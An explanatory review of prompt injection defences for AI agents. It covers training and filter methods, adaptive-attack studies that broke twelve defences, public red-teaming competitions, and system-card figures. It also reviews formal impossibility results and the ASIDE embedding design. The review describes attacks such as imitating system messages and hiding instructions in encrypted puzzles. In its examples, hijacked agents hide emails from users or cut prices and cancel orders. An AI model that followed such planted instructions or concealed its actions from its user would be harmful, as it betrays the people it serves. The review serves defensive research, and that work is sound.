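Training and filters now stop most prompt injections, but nobody has shown that they can reliably stop an attacker who studies them and keeps trying. In October 2025 researchers broke twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Models have become much more resistant since then. On a benchmark from early 2026, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2 per cent with 15.

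### How the defences work

Training often starts from a ranking of sources, such as OpenAI's order from system messages down to tool output. The developer prepares conversations in which two sources conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to send a file to a stranger. Training then makes the model more likely to write the summary and less likely to send the file. The examples must also include lower-ranked instructions that the model should follow, or the model will learn to ignore reasonable requests.

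StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the separation more explicit by putting the request and the outside data into separate fields, with reserved markers between them. The researchers trained a model on examples with instructions planted in the data field, where the correct output always answered the original request.

SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, uses preference training. Each training example pairs an output that does the user's task with one that follows the planted instruction. Training makes the first output more likely relative to the second. Meta SecAlign applies the method to a larger, general-purpose model.

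A model trained in these ways may learn to resist only the kinds of attack in its training examples. Developers can get a wider range by training a second model to attack the first, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its output achieves a goal. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model of this kind. The training works as follows:

1. OpenAI sets up a scenario, such as an agent reading email, and decides which part of it GPT-Red controls.
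2. GPT-Red writes an attack, receives the defending model's response, and revises the attack.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defending model earns one if it resists and also completes the user's task.
4. Training updates both models, so GPT-Red needs new attacks as the defenders improve.

The reward for completing the task matters because a model that refuses to do anything is very hard to hijack. OpenAI spent as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and it keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

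Filters are separate classifiers, usually much smaller than the assistant's own model, and a developer can add one without retraining the assistant. An input filter scans a web page or email before the model acts on it and estimates whether the text contains an injection. An action filter checks the tool call that the model proposes and blocks it if it seems dangerous, so it may catch an attack whose wording looked innocent.

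A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate messages and actions. Filters and trained models both make statistical judgements, whereas ordinary software around a model can enforce fixed limits.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

The easiest way to test a defence is to collect attacks that worked on earlier models, run them, and report the share that succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this produces misleading results. A defence's designers often know the attacks in the collection and may have trained it on similar ones. A model can learn to recognise familiar phrases without learning to ignore instructions in web pages in general.

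Real attackers can also find out how a defence works, see what it blocks and change their approach. An adaptive attack copies this process by revising the planted text against one particular defence until the attack works or the attempts run out. Researchers in image recognition learned years ago that they needed such tests, because simple variants of known attacks kept breaking defences that had seemed strong. Nasr and colleagues think that tests of language model defences are now worse than tests of image recognition defences were a decade ago.

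The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Florian Tramèr, who had forecast the "disaster" in 2023. They chose twelve defences, two of which (RPO and Circuit Breakers) were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of their automated attacks used a language model to propose texts, scored the results, and based new attempts on the best ones. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

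The team tested most of the prompt injection defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks. The table shows how often the automated adaptive attacks succeeded.

| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from other text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
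| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks | 96% or 98%, depending on the attack |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on planted instructions | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Adds preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text for injections | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text for injections | 71% |
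| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1 per cent of them. Data Sentinel had reportedly missed almost no attacks in its original tests, which included some adaptive ones. A defence can therefore pass an adaptive test if the test's attacker is weak.

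Most of the attacks on the trained models worked by imitating system messages, which fits the evidence that models infer the source of text partly from its style. Many of the attacks that got past the filters contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter couldn't have flagged them without also blocking a lot of ordinary text. Combining several filters didn't solve this.

The defences may still be useful in practice despite these results. The percentages for the automated attacks reflect the best result of a search, not the chance that a single malicious email will work. The search program also had help that a criminal would rarely get, such as the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The team wanted to know whether somebody could break each defence, and set no tight limit on the resources used.

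In the human competition, attacks look much more successful when counted by challenge than by submission. Between them, the participants beat all 40 challenges, but the success rate per submission ranged from 0 to 24 per cent depending on the model. In the challenge that tested MELON, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning succeeded 11.1 per cent of the time without the defence and 0.4 per cent with it. People still found 69 successful attacks on MELON across all models, but a defence that makes each attempt much less likely to work has some value.

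PromptGuard showed no such benefit. For five of six models, a larger share of submitted attacks succeeded with the filter than without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably came from who took part in each challenge and how hard they tried.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as part of a broader defence, because they are easy to add and they stop unsophisticated attacks. Microsoft, for example, combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a separate detection tool, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Nasr and colleagues also drew a lesson about training from image recognition, where training gave meaningful protection only if it continually generated new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red follows the same principle.

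### A public competition against leading models

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition to find out how often people could hijack the leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of them, or about 3 per cent.

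The competition had 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tried to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the attack counted as a success only if the assistant's final answer also hid what had happened. This requirement is sensible because few users read the log of an agent's actions.

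The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 13 models, including a version of Meta SecAlign, failed some of the time. More capable models were only slightly more resistant on average. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, which suggests the models share weaknesses. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

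The participants had advantages over real attackers because they could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong, because the results also depend on the attackers' skill. When OpenAI recreated the competition internally, human testers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13 per cent of scenarios, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent.

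In 2025, people were still better attackers than automated programs. On a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. GPT-Red was trained far more heavily for attacking than that program, and OpenAI made the comparison itself. But if specialised models can now find attacks that people miss, a low success rate in a human competition is less reassuring than it was.

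GPT-Red also worked outside simulations, when OpenAI tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Attackers can often try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success grows in the same way as the risk from small privacy leaks, reaching 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ after *k* attempts.

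Measured success rates rise more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92 per cent.

The table compares the Opus 4.5 figures with the formula. The last column shows the results if, instead, each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5, or about 4.7 per cent.

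| Attempts | Measured | Same rate in every scenario | Some scenarios never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The simple formula's prediction is far too high at 100 attempts, while the version with two kinds of scenario fits well. Only the middle row tests that version, because its two numbers were chosen to match the first and last rows. Other mixtures would also fit, so the fit doesn't prove this one is right. Any explanation still has to account for failures clustering in some scenarios, because an attacker who has failed 50 times in one scenario has probably picked a hard one.

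A test of a later model, Opus 5, shows the clustering directly. An attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5 per cent in that scenario and zero in the other 13, which averages to 0.54 per cent. Under the simple formula, about two-thirds of the scenarios would have had at least one successful attack.

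Repeating the same sort of attack may achieve little against tasks in the resistant group, though a different type of attack might work. The average understates the risk to users whose tasks are in the weak group, and an attacker who can find out which tasks are weak will concentrate on those.

In actual use, each failed injection may also leave a suspicious email or web page for someone to find, and attackers usually can't see how a stranger's assistant responded. A test that allows 200 attempts without penalty is therefore harsher than most real situations, although an attacker can get around much of this by buying access to the same assistant and practising on it.

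### Anthropic's figures from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

Anthropic publishes more detailed figures than most developers, but its tests have changed several times. The 4.7 per cent for Opus 4.5 and the 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 come from different benchmarks, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the models improved. Anthropic stopped using the older benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum.

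A model's resistance to attacks can depend heavily on the setting. In early 2026, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

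Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, shows that the later Opus 4.8 did not match the perfect coding score. It failed on 7 per cent of attempts in the coding test, or 17 per cent without extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts. Stronger attacks are a more likely explanation than a weaker model, but nobody could have predicted these failures from the earlier failure rate of zero.

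The Opus 5 card tests both models with the same attacks, so the comparison is fair. The table shows results with extended thinking. Each cell gives the percentage of all attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Extra safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | None | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 |
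| Coding | 200 | Input filter | 2.09%, 15 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer screen | 200 | None | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 |
| Computer screen | 200 | Input filter | 5.11%, 8 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | None | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |
| Browser | 10 | Input and action filters | 0.08%, 1 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

From one Opus model to the next, the success rate per attempt without safeguards fell by about 90% in every setting. This improvement came from the model alone. But in coding, an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios.

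The coding test may also overstate how well Opus 5 resists attacks. The attacking program trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran the program's attacks on Opus 5. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might have succeeded more often.

The filters' effects varied. In coding, the input filter stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5. For Opus 4.8 on a computer screen, it reduced successful attempts by less than a third, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from seven to eight. The filter is unlikely to have caused that increase, so differences of one or two scenarios in this table are probably due to chance.

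Newer models are not always more resistant. In the browser test, Claude Mythos 5 failed in 71 of 129 scenarios without safeguards, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 failed in nine. But Mythos 5 did better on the new Gray Swan benchmark. A company choosing a model for a browser assistant would therefore need results from browser tests rather than an overall score.

### The zero in 129 browser scenarios

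The last row of the table led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attacks succeeded in that test, but it combined Opus 5 with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which uses both an input filter and an action filter. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with extended thinking on and 15 with it off.

Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that always has at least the input filter. Auto mode is optional, and a user with it off is better protected than the unfiltered model but less protected than the model that scored zero. Anthropic gives no browser result for Cowork with auto mode off.

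Zero failures in 129 scenarios also doesn't prove that Opus 5 never fails. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations it might face, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent would be consistent with the result at the 95 per cent confidence level. But Anthropic selected the scenarios so that the model always encountered the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. On the other hand, the test included only attacks that Anthropic's professional testers had thought of.

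Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive, but doesn't explain the most important detail, which is whether the testers could revise their attacks against auto mode specifically. The filters cut Mythos 5's failed scenarios from 71 to none, whereas adaptive attacks beat most of the filters in the 2025 study more than 90 per cent of the time. Auto mode may be much better than those filters, or the testers may have aimed their attacks at the model and hardly tried to get past auto mode's filters.

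Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past the two filters independently, because one checks incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. If each missed 5 per cent of attacks independently, both would miss only 0.25 per cent. But both could miss an attack because it looks like routine business. The Gray Swan competition's organisers deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work, such as marking an email as read. These would be hard for an action filter to distinguish from what the user wanted.

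Anthropic's earlier system cards included a live competition in which outsiders attacked the latest model for rewards. The competition for Opus 5 was still in preparation when its system card came out. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic had previously treated even a 1 per cent success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. The zero success rate is the best result yet for a browser agent with filters, but it comes from Anthropic, which makes both the model and the filters.

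### Comparing developers

The Opus 5 card also compares models from different developers on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from another public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Gray Swan built it with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers, including Anthropic.

An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Muse Spark was the most resistant model from another developer. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't consider the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro comparable, because participants in the competition had attacked that model directly.

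Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but the set-up didn't obviously favour Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others with whatever protection their developers gave customers. A more serious limitation is that the test used a fixed set of attacks. Organisers of the first Gray Swan competition gave each developer the attacks that had succeeded against its models, to help improve them, so a good score may partly reflect what a developer had learned from earlier competitions.

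OpenAI's own figures for Sol depend heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Known attacks through connected apps | 0% |
| Stronger known attacks through search and other tools | 9% |
| GPT-Red, direct attacks typed by a user | 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks in outside material | 3.77% of attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, run by Anthropic | 3.1% for one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |

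The first two results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.1 had failed the same tests 35 and 58 per cent of the time. The 0.05 per cent rate comes from the GPT-Red announcement in July and covers only users who try to override the assistant's instructions themselves. OpenAI added the figure for indirect attacks to the system card in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The indirect figure is about 75 times the 0.05 per cent rate, and is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

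Even the ranking of models can change from one test to another. In OpenAI's indirect test, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, was the most resistant, with attacks succeeding in 2.94 per cent of attempts, and Sol was the least resistant. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Luna was the least resistant, with 43.9 per cent of attacks succeeding within 15 attempts. The two tests measure different things, and neither predicts how often real attacks will succeed. TechRepublic also says that OpenAI's percentages don't predict this, and that independent tests are still necessary.

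Training against GPT-Red seems to protect models, at least from attacks like GPT-Red's. Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time against Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in needless refusals, so the improvement didn't come merely from the model doing less.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose with the next model from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent per query. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, about an 18-fold reduction in two months.

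But OpenAI continued to use its GPT-Red approach to train Astra, and also used GPT-Red's tests to evaluate the model. A model that has practised against one kind of attacker may do worse against another. In a separate test of jailbreaks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. It doesn't report a similar split for prompt injection, so the prompt injection result is weaker evidence of resistance to new kinds of attack.

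A rate of 0.21 per cent can still matter when the same model runs in many mailboxes. If an attacker sent planted instructions to a million assistants and 0.21 per cent of them followed the instructions, about 2,100 people would have a hijacked assistant. The actual number could be very different, because copies of one model tend to respond to the same text in the same way. Most texts would fail against almost all the assistants, but one that worked might hijack far more than 2,100.

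## Is a complete fix inside the model impossible?

Nobody has proved that a language model can never be fully resistant to prompt injection. Several formal results show that particular kinds of defence can't give a guarantee, but each depends on assumptions that a real product may not meet. Even a much better model would face a different problem, because some tasks require an assistant to act on what a stranger's message says, and the message may be false.

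People who call the problem unsolvable may mean any of three things:

1. No present model is fully resistant.
2. No model of the present kind can be, however well its developer trains it.
3. No useful system that reads untrusted text can be, whatever its design.

Experiments strongly support the claim about present models. All 13 models in Gray Swan's public competition failed some of the time, and even Claude Opus 5 failed in some scenarios when Anthropic tested it without filters. The research review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the defences tested so far reduce the risk but are not a general solution.

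Tests of existing models can't settle the two broader claims. The stronger arguments are mathematical, but an essay in ACM Queue gives an informal reason to expect future models to fail too. A model works with probabilities and learns from a limited set of examples, so it can't be relied on to follow a rule in every case. That is a good reason to expect occasional failures, but it doesn't show whether they would happen once in a hundred attempts or once in a trillion.

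### Rare behaviour can still be prompted

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training that makes a bad behaviour rare can stop a user from bringing it back. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt, and training makes it small. But each sentence in a prompt changes the weights. If a sentence is much more typical of the bad source, the model's next words shift towards that source. Wolf and colleagues proved that a bad enough prompt needs only about this many sentences:

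(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In this formula, β measures how much the two sources differ per sentence, and ε is roughly how far the model's behaviour may still fall short of the bad source's. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer barely lengthens the prompt needed to trigger it. The team estimated β at about 20 for one behaviour in Meta's Llama 2. At that value, making α a million times smaller adds less than one sentence to the prompt.

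They also tested this on a real model, Llama 2. They trained one copy to be disagreeable, then used its sentences as prompts for the ordinary chat version, which became disagreeable after about three sentences. A standing instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

The theorem assumes a distinct bad source that stays bad whatever the prompt contains, which is a stronger condition than a tiny chance of a bad output. Nobody can extract such a source from a real model to check the assumption, so Wolf's team had to use the disagreeable copy as a stand-in.

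The result fits jailbreaks best, because there the attacker writes the prompt. It also extends to cases where a developer's fixed instructions come first, which is closer to an assistant reading an email. But the theory scores each sentence for good or bad behaviour, regardless of who asked for it. That works better for rudeness than for injection, where sending a file is right if the user asked for it and wrong if a stranger did.

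### What filters can't see

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues looked at filters that judge text by its meaning. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no general procedure can always determine from a program's code whether it will do something forbidden. A filter therefore can't reliably recognise all the malware a model might write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

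Their other argument covers texts of limited length. Suppose a model can encode its output in any way the user asks, and the user can decode it. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a forbidden text in disguise, so a filter that sees only the answer would have to block everything to stop every disguised text. Even a model restricted to two permitted answers could reveal a forbidden text one binary digit at a time.

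This result is mainly about jailbreaks, since the person receiving the text wants it and knows the code. The same reasoning applies to an injection that sends private data to an attacker's server. It holds for products whose models can follow complicated encoding instructions, particularly if the models can run code. The proof doesn't cover filters that examine the model's internal state. A product can also avoid the problem by allowing only a short list of approved outputs, though that makes it less useful. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a security problem and controlling what the model can access.

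*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that use less computing power than the model they protect. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which let someone lock a message quickly but force anyone else to do a set amount of computation to open it. An attacker puts a harmful instruction in a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, the model has enough time to recover the instruction, but a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

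Developers do usually choose small, fast filters, so that part of the set-up is realistic, but the model is less so. Ball and colleagues proved that such filters can't protect some models, and they designed their example model to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. They admit that its behaviour may be "contrived". In the nearest real case, Grok decrypted an attacker's instructions on a web page after filters had failed to read them. A filter could at least have blocked that page because it contained encrypted text, whereas Ball's prompts look normal.

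Ball and colleagues wrote about users who want harmful answers, but a web page could also carry a hidden instruction, so their argument covers both jailbreaks and injection. They also proved a similar result for filters that check the model's output, including filters with more computing power than the model. For that proof, they had to construct the definition of harm as well as the model.

None of this rules out a fix inside the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that good judgement has to be part of the model, because nobody can reliably add it from outside.

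*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns a program that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. A safe prompt can be changed little by little until it becomes unsafe. If the program leaves every safe prompt alone, and small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output, it must also leave unchanged a prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Under further assumptions, some prompts beyond the boundary stay unsafe after rewriting. This limits defences against injection, but the result explicitly excludes systems that can reject a prompt, as an ordinary product filter can, and changes to the model itself.

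### A theorem about injection itself

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) tried to prove directly that present models can't prevent injection perfectly. They require a model's decisions about calling tools, refusing requests and saving memories to depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. If two texts mean the same thing, the model must give each possible decision exactly the same probability.

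Their argument has three steps:

1. Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representations. The best possible guess about where a piece of text came from is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), if both sources are equally likely. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical patterns of internal states and 1 when the patterns never overlap. Any overlap therefore causes some errors.
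2. The model combines information from every part of its input, so untrusted text can influence the states from which it computes its decisions.
3. Training uses a finite number of examples, but people can encode the same meaning in infinitely many ways. Training therefore can't guarantee that the model treats them all alike.

The lack of a guarantee does not show that a complete fix is impossible, because a model could meet the requirement even if no one can prove it from the training examples. The error formula depends on an overlap that Pant and colleagues demonstrate only for the model's first step, where a given word always becomes the same list of numbers. They assume the overlap for the later states, which also reflect the context and which the model uses to make its decisions.

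The requirement is a poor measure of security. A model that obeyed every stranger, regardless of wording, would meet it. A model would fail it if rewording an email raised the chance of an unwanted tool call from one in a billion to two in a billion. So failing the requirement doesn't mean a model will be hijacked in practice.

The description of shared processing fits most current assistants, and the argument covers both injection and jailbreaks. But the theorem doesn't apply when software outside the model decides which actions to allow. It also doesn't apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that block untrusted text from influencing certain computations. Pant and colleagues compare the situation to buffer overflows, in which data written to a computer's memory ends up running as code. Engineers contained those over about three decades with several layers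 of protection, even though computers went on storing code and data in the same memory.

### The claim that no amount of training will work

In July 2026 MIT Technology Review reported on the role-confusion study by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell. According to a passage of the article quoted by Slashdot, the researchers think no amount of training would fully solve the problem, because roles are a fundamental part of how language models work. The reasoning is that models recognise a role by its style, and an attacker can imitate any style, so planted text can always be made to seem to come from a trusted source.

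"Always" goes further than the evidence, because Ye and colleagues showed only that role confusion predicts successful attacks in a few existing models. Cui and Ye told the magazine that they had since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Those additional models make the finding more general, but developers trained them all in broadly similar ways. Proving that training can't work would require showing that every possible training method leaves the model dependent on style. The study's measurements give some reason to doubt that, because role tags had more effect in some models than in others, which suggests that training can change how much a model relies on them.

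The claim is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Ye worded it more carefully than the headline claim did, telling the magazine there was "a real probability" that the problem was "fundamentally unsolvable". The team also proposes research on how models represent roles in its extended write-up, and Schneier quotes the researchers as saying that roles "deserve a lot more study". Willison (2026) went too far in taking the study as confirmation that models can't be made to distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input.

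### Models that separate data from the start

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Egor Zverev and other researchers developed a test of how well models keep instructions and data apart. They took thousands of tasks and added an unrelated instruction to each, sometimes in the part meant for instructions and sometimes in the part meant for data. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second.

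Larger and more capable models did no better, and often did worse. For example, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4. The researchers suspected that more data and bigger models wouldn't solve the problem without specific countermeasures. However, they put the instructions in the system message and the data in the user's message. Developers train chat models to obey users, so some of the low scores may reflect models following instructions in the user's message, as they were trained to do.

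Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, then changed how the model receives data. In an ordinary model, the word "send" enters as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email. ASIDE leaves the numbers alone for instructions but rotates them for data:

1. The surrounding software marks each token as instruction or data according to its source, so nothing written in an email can change the mark.
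2. For data, the model splits the token's list of numbers into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*).
3. Further training teaches the model to use the difference.

The rotation adds no parameters and preserves the distances between data words, so the model can reuse much of what it has already learned. The researchers converted six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters by training them on about 52,000 ordinary examples and no attacks. The converted models' separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of unmodified models given the same training, and they were about as useful on most measures.

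The table shows average attack success rates on standard tests of indirect injection.

| Test | Ordinary models | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, inputs similar to the training data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, inputs unlike the training data | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results for individual models. In the last test, the success rate fell from 45.3 to 7.6 per cent for Qwen3 8B but rose from 45.3 to 50.2 per cent for Llama 2 7B. ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned set of numbers to each data token instead of rotating it, gave no consistent improvement.

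The rotation itself seems to help, since an ASIDE model followed planted text almost twice as often when the researchers left that text unrotated. But a clear label isn't enough to stop attacks. In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, yet attacks in the last test still succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent for the ordinary version. As in the studies of internal signals, the necessary information was present inside the model but often didn't change its behaviour.

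ASIDE shows that a language model can represent instructions and data differently. It also removes one premise of the theorem by Pant and colleagues, that a word enters the model identically whatever its source. The model still mixes the two kinds of text in later layers, so ASIDE offers no guarantee. The tests involved fairly small models and single exchanges, and standard benchmarks are weak evidence of how ASIDE would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it. The researchers did not combine ASIDE with training against attacks, and the combination might work better than either method alone.

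Later work on SecAlign, which separates data through training instead of rotation, points to a problem that better labels can't solve.

### When the right action depends on the document

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Even if the assistant knows for certain that the email is data from outside, it still has to decide whether to pay. It can't process genuine refunds if it ignores every such statement, but believing them all would let anyone get a refund by claiming approval.

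Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to analyse what an agent should do. Whether an action is appropriate depends on who asked for it, who receives the result, whose interests it affects, what it involves and who authorised it. An attacker can lie about any of these, or can instead invent a good reason for acting, such as an important client who has been waiting since Monday. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that any fixed policy will either accept some false claims or block some legitimate requests.

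A test of current defences used 4,200 pairs of work emails written to differ in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, while the other made an ordinary request. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing.

| Model | Replied when the email claimed permission | Replied to the ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
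| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| SecAlign 70B | 88.2% | 85.1% |

The false claim made little difference to either model. Most failures came from a model doing more than the user had asked, and they were more common in SecAlign, which was trained to resist injections. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that this training didn't prepare it for a system message that allowed some actions but not others. In a separate test with 4,300 planted instructions, neither model sent the email the attacker wanted, but SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6 per cent of the instructions, while Llama warned about 89.8 per cent.

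False context was much more effective when an automated attacker could keep revising it. These revised attacks succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99 per cent of fixed attacks.

The impossibility argument assumes that the agent can't check what it reads. An accounts clerk who received the refund request would have the same problem, and would probably phone the department head. An assistant could look for the approval in a record that the sender can't edit, or ask its user. Some requests will always be impossible to verify, and no person or AI can get all of those right, which limits what any fix could achieve.

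It also doesn't follow that every useful system must be insecure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) presents computer-checked proofs about agents that settle on a plan before reading any untrusted text. It compares each agent with a reference agent for the same plan to see whether injection can leak more than the plan itself would reveal. Some of the 25 example agents passed and others failed. To pass, an agent needed, among other things, restrictions that took effect before it read any untrusted text. The method covers only leaks and excludes agents whose model chooses every step as it goes. For the agents that pass, security comes from limits on what a deceived model can do, so the model doesn't have to recognise the attack.

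## Can an assistant be designed so that a deceived model does little harm?

Ordinary software around a model can greatly limit what an attacker gains by deceiving it. Several designs have stopped all or nearly all of the unauthorised actions in standard tests. They work by taking abilities away from the assistant, so it usually completes fewer tasks. They also don't control what the assistant writes, so a deceived assistant can still give its user a false summary.

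These designs all assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) thought it unlikely that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees while relying on current language models. They asked instead what useful agents developers could safely build today. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

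### Removing one of three ingredients

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out.

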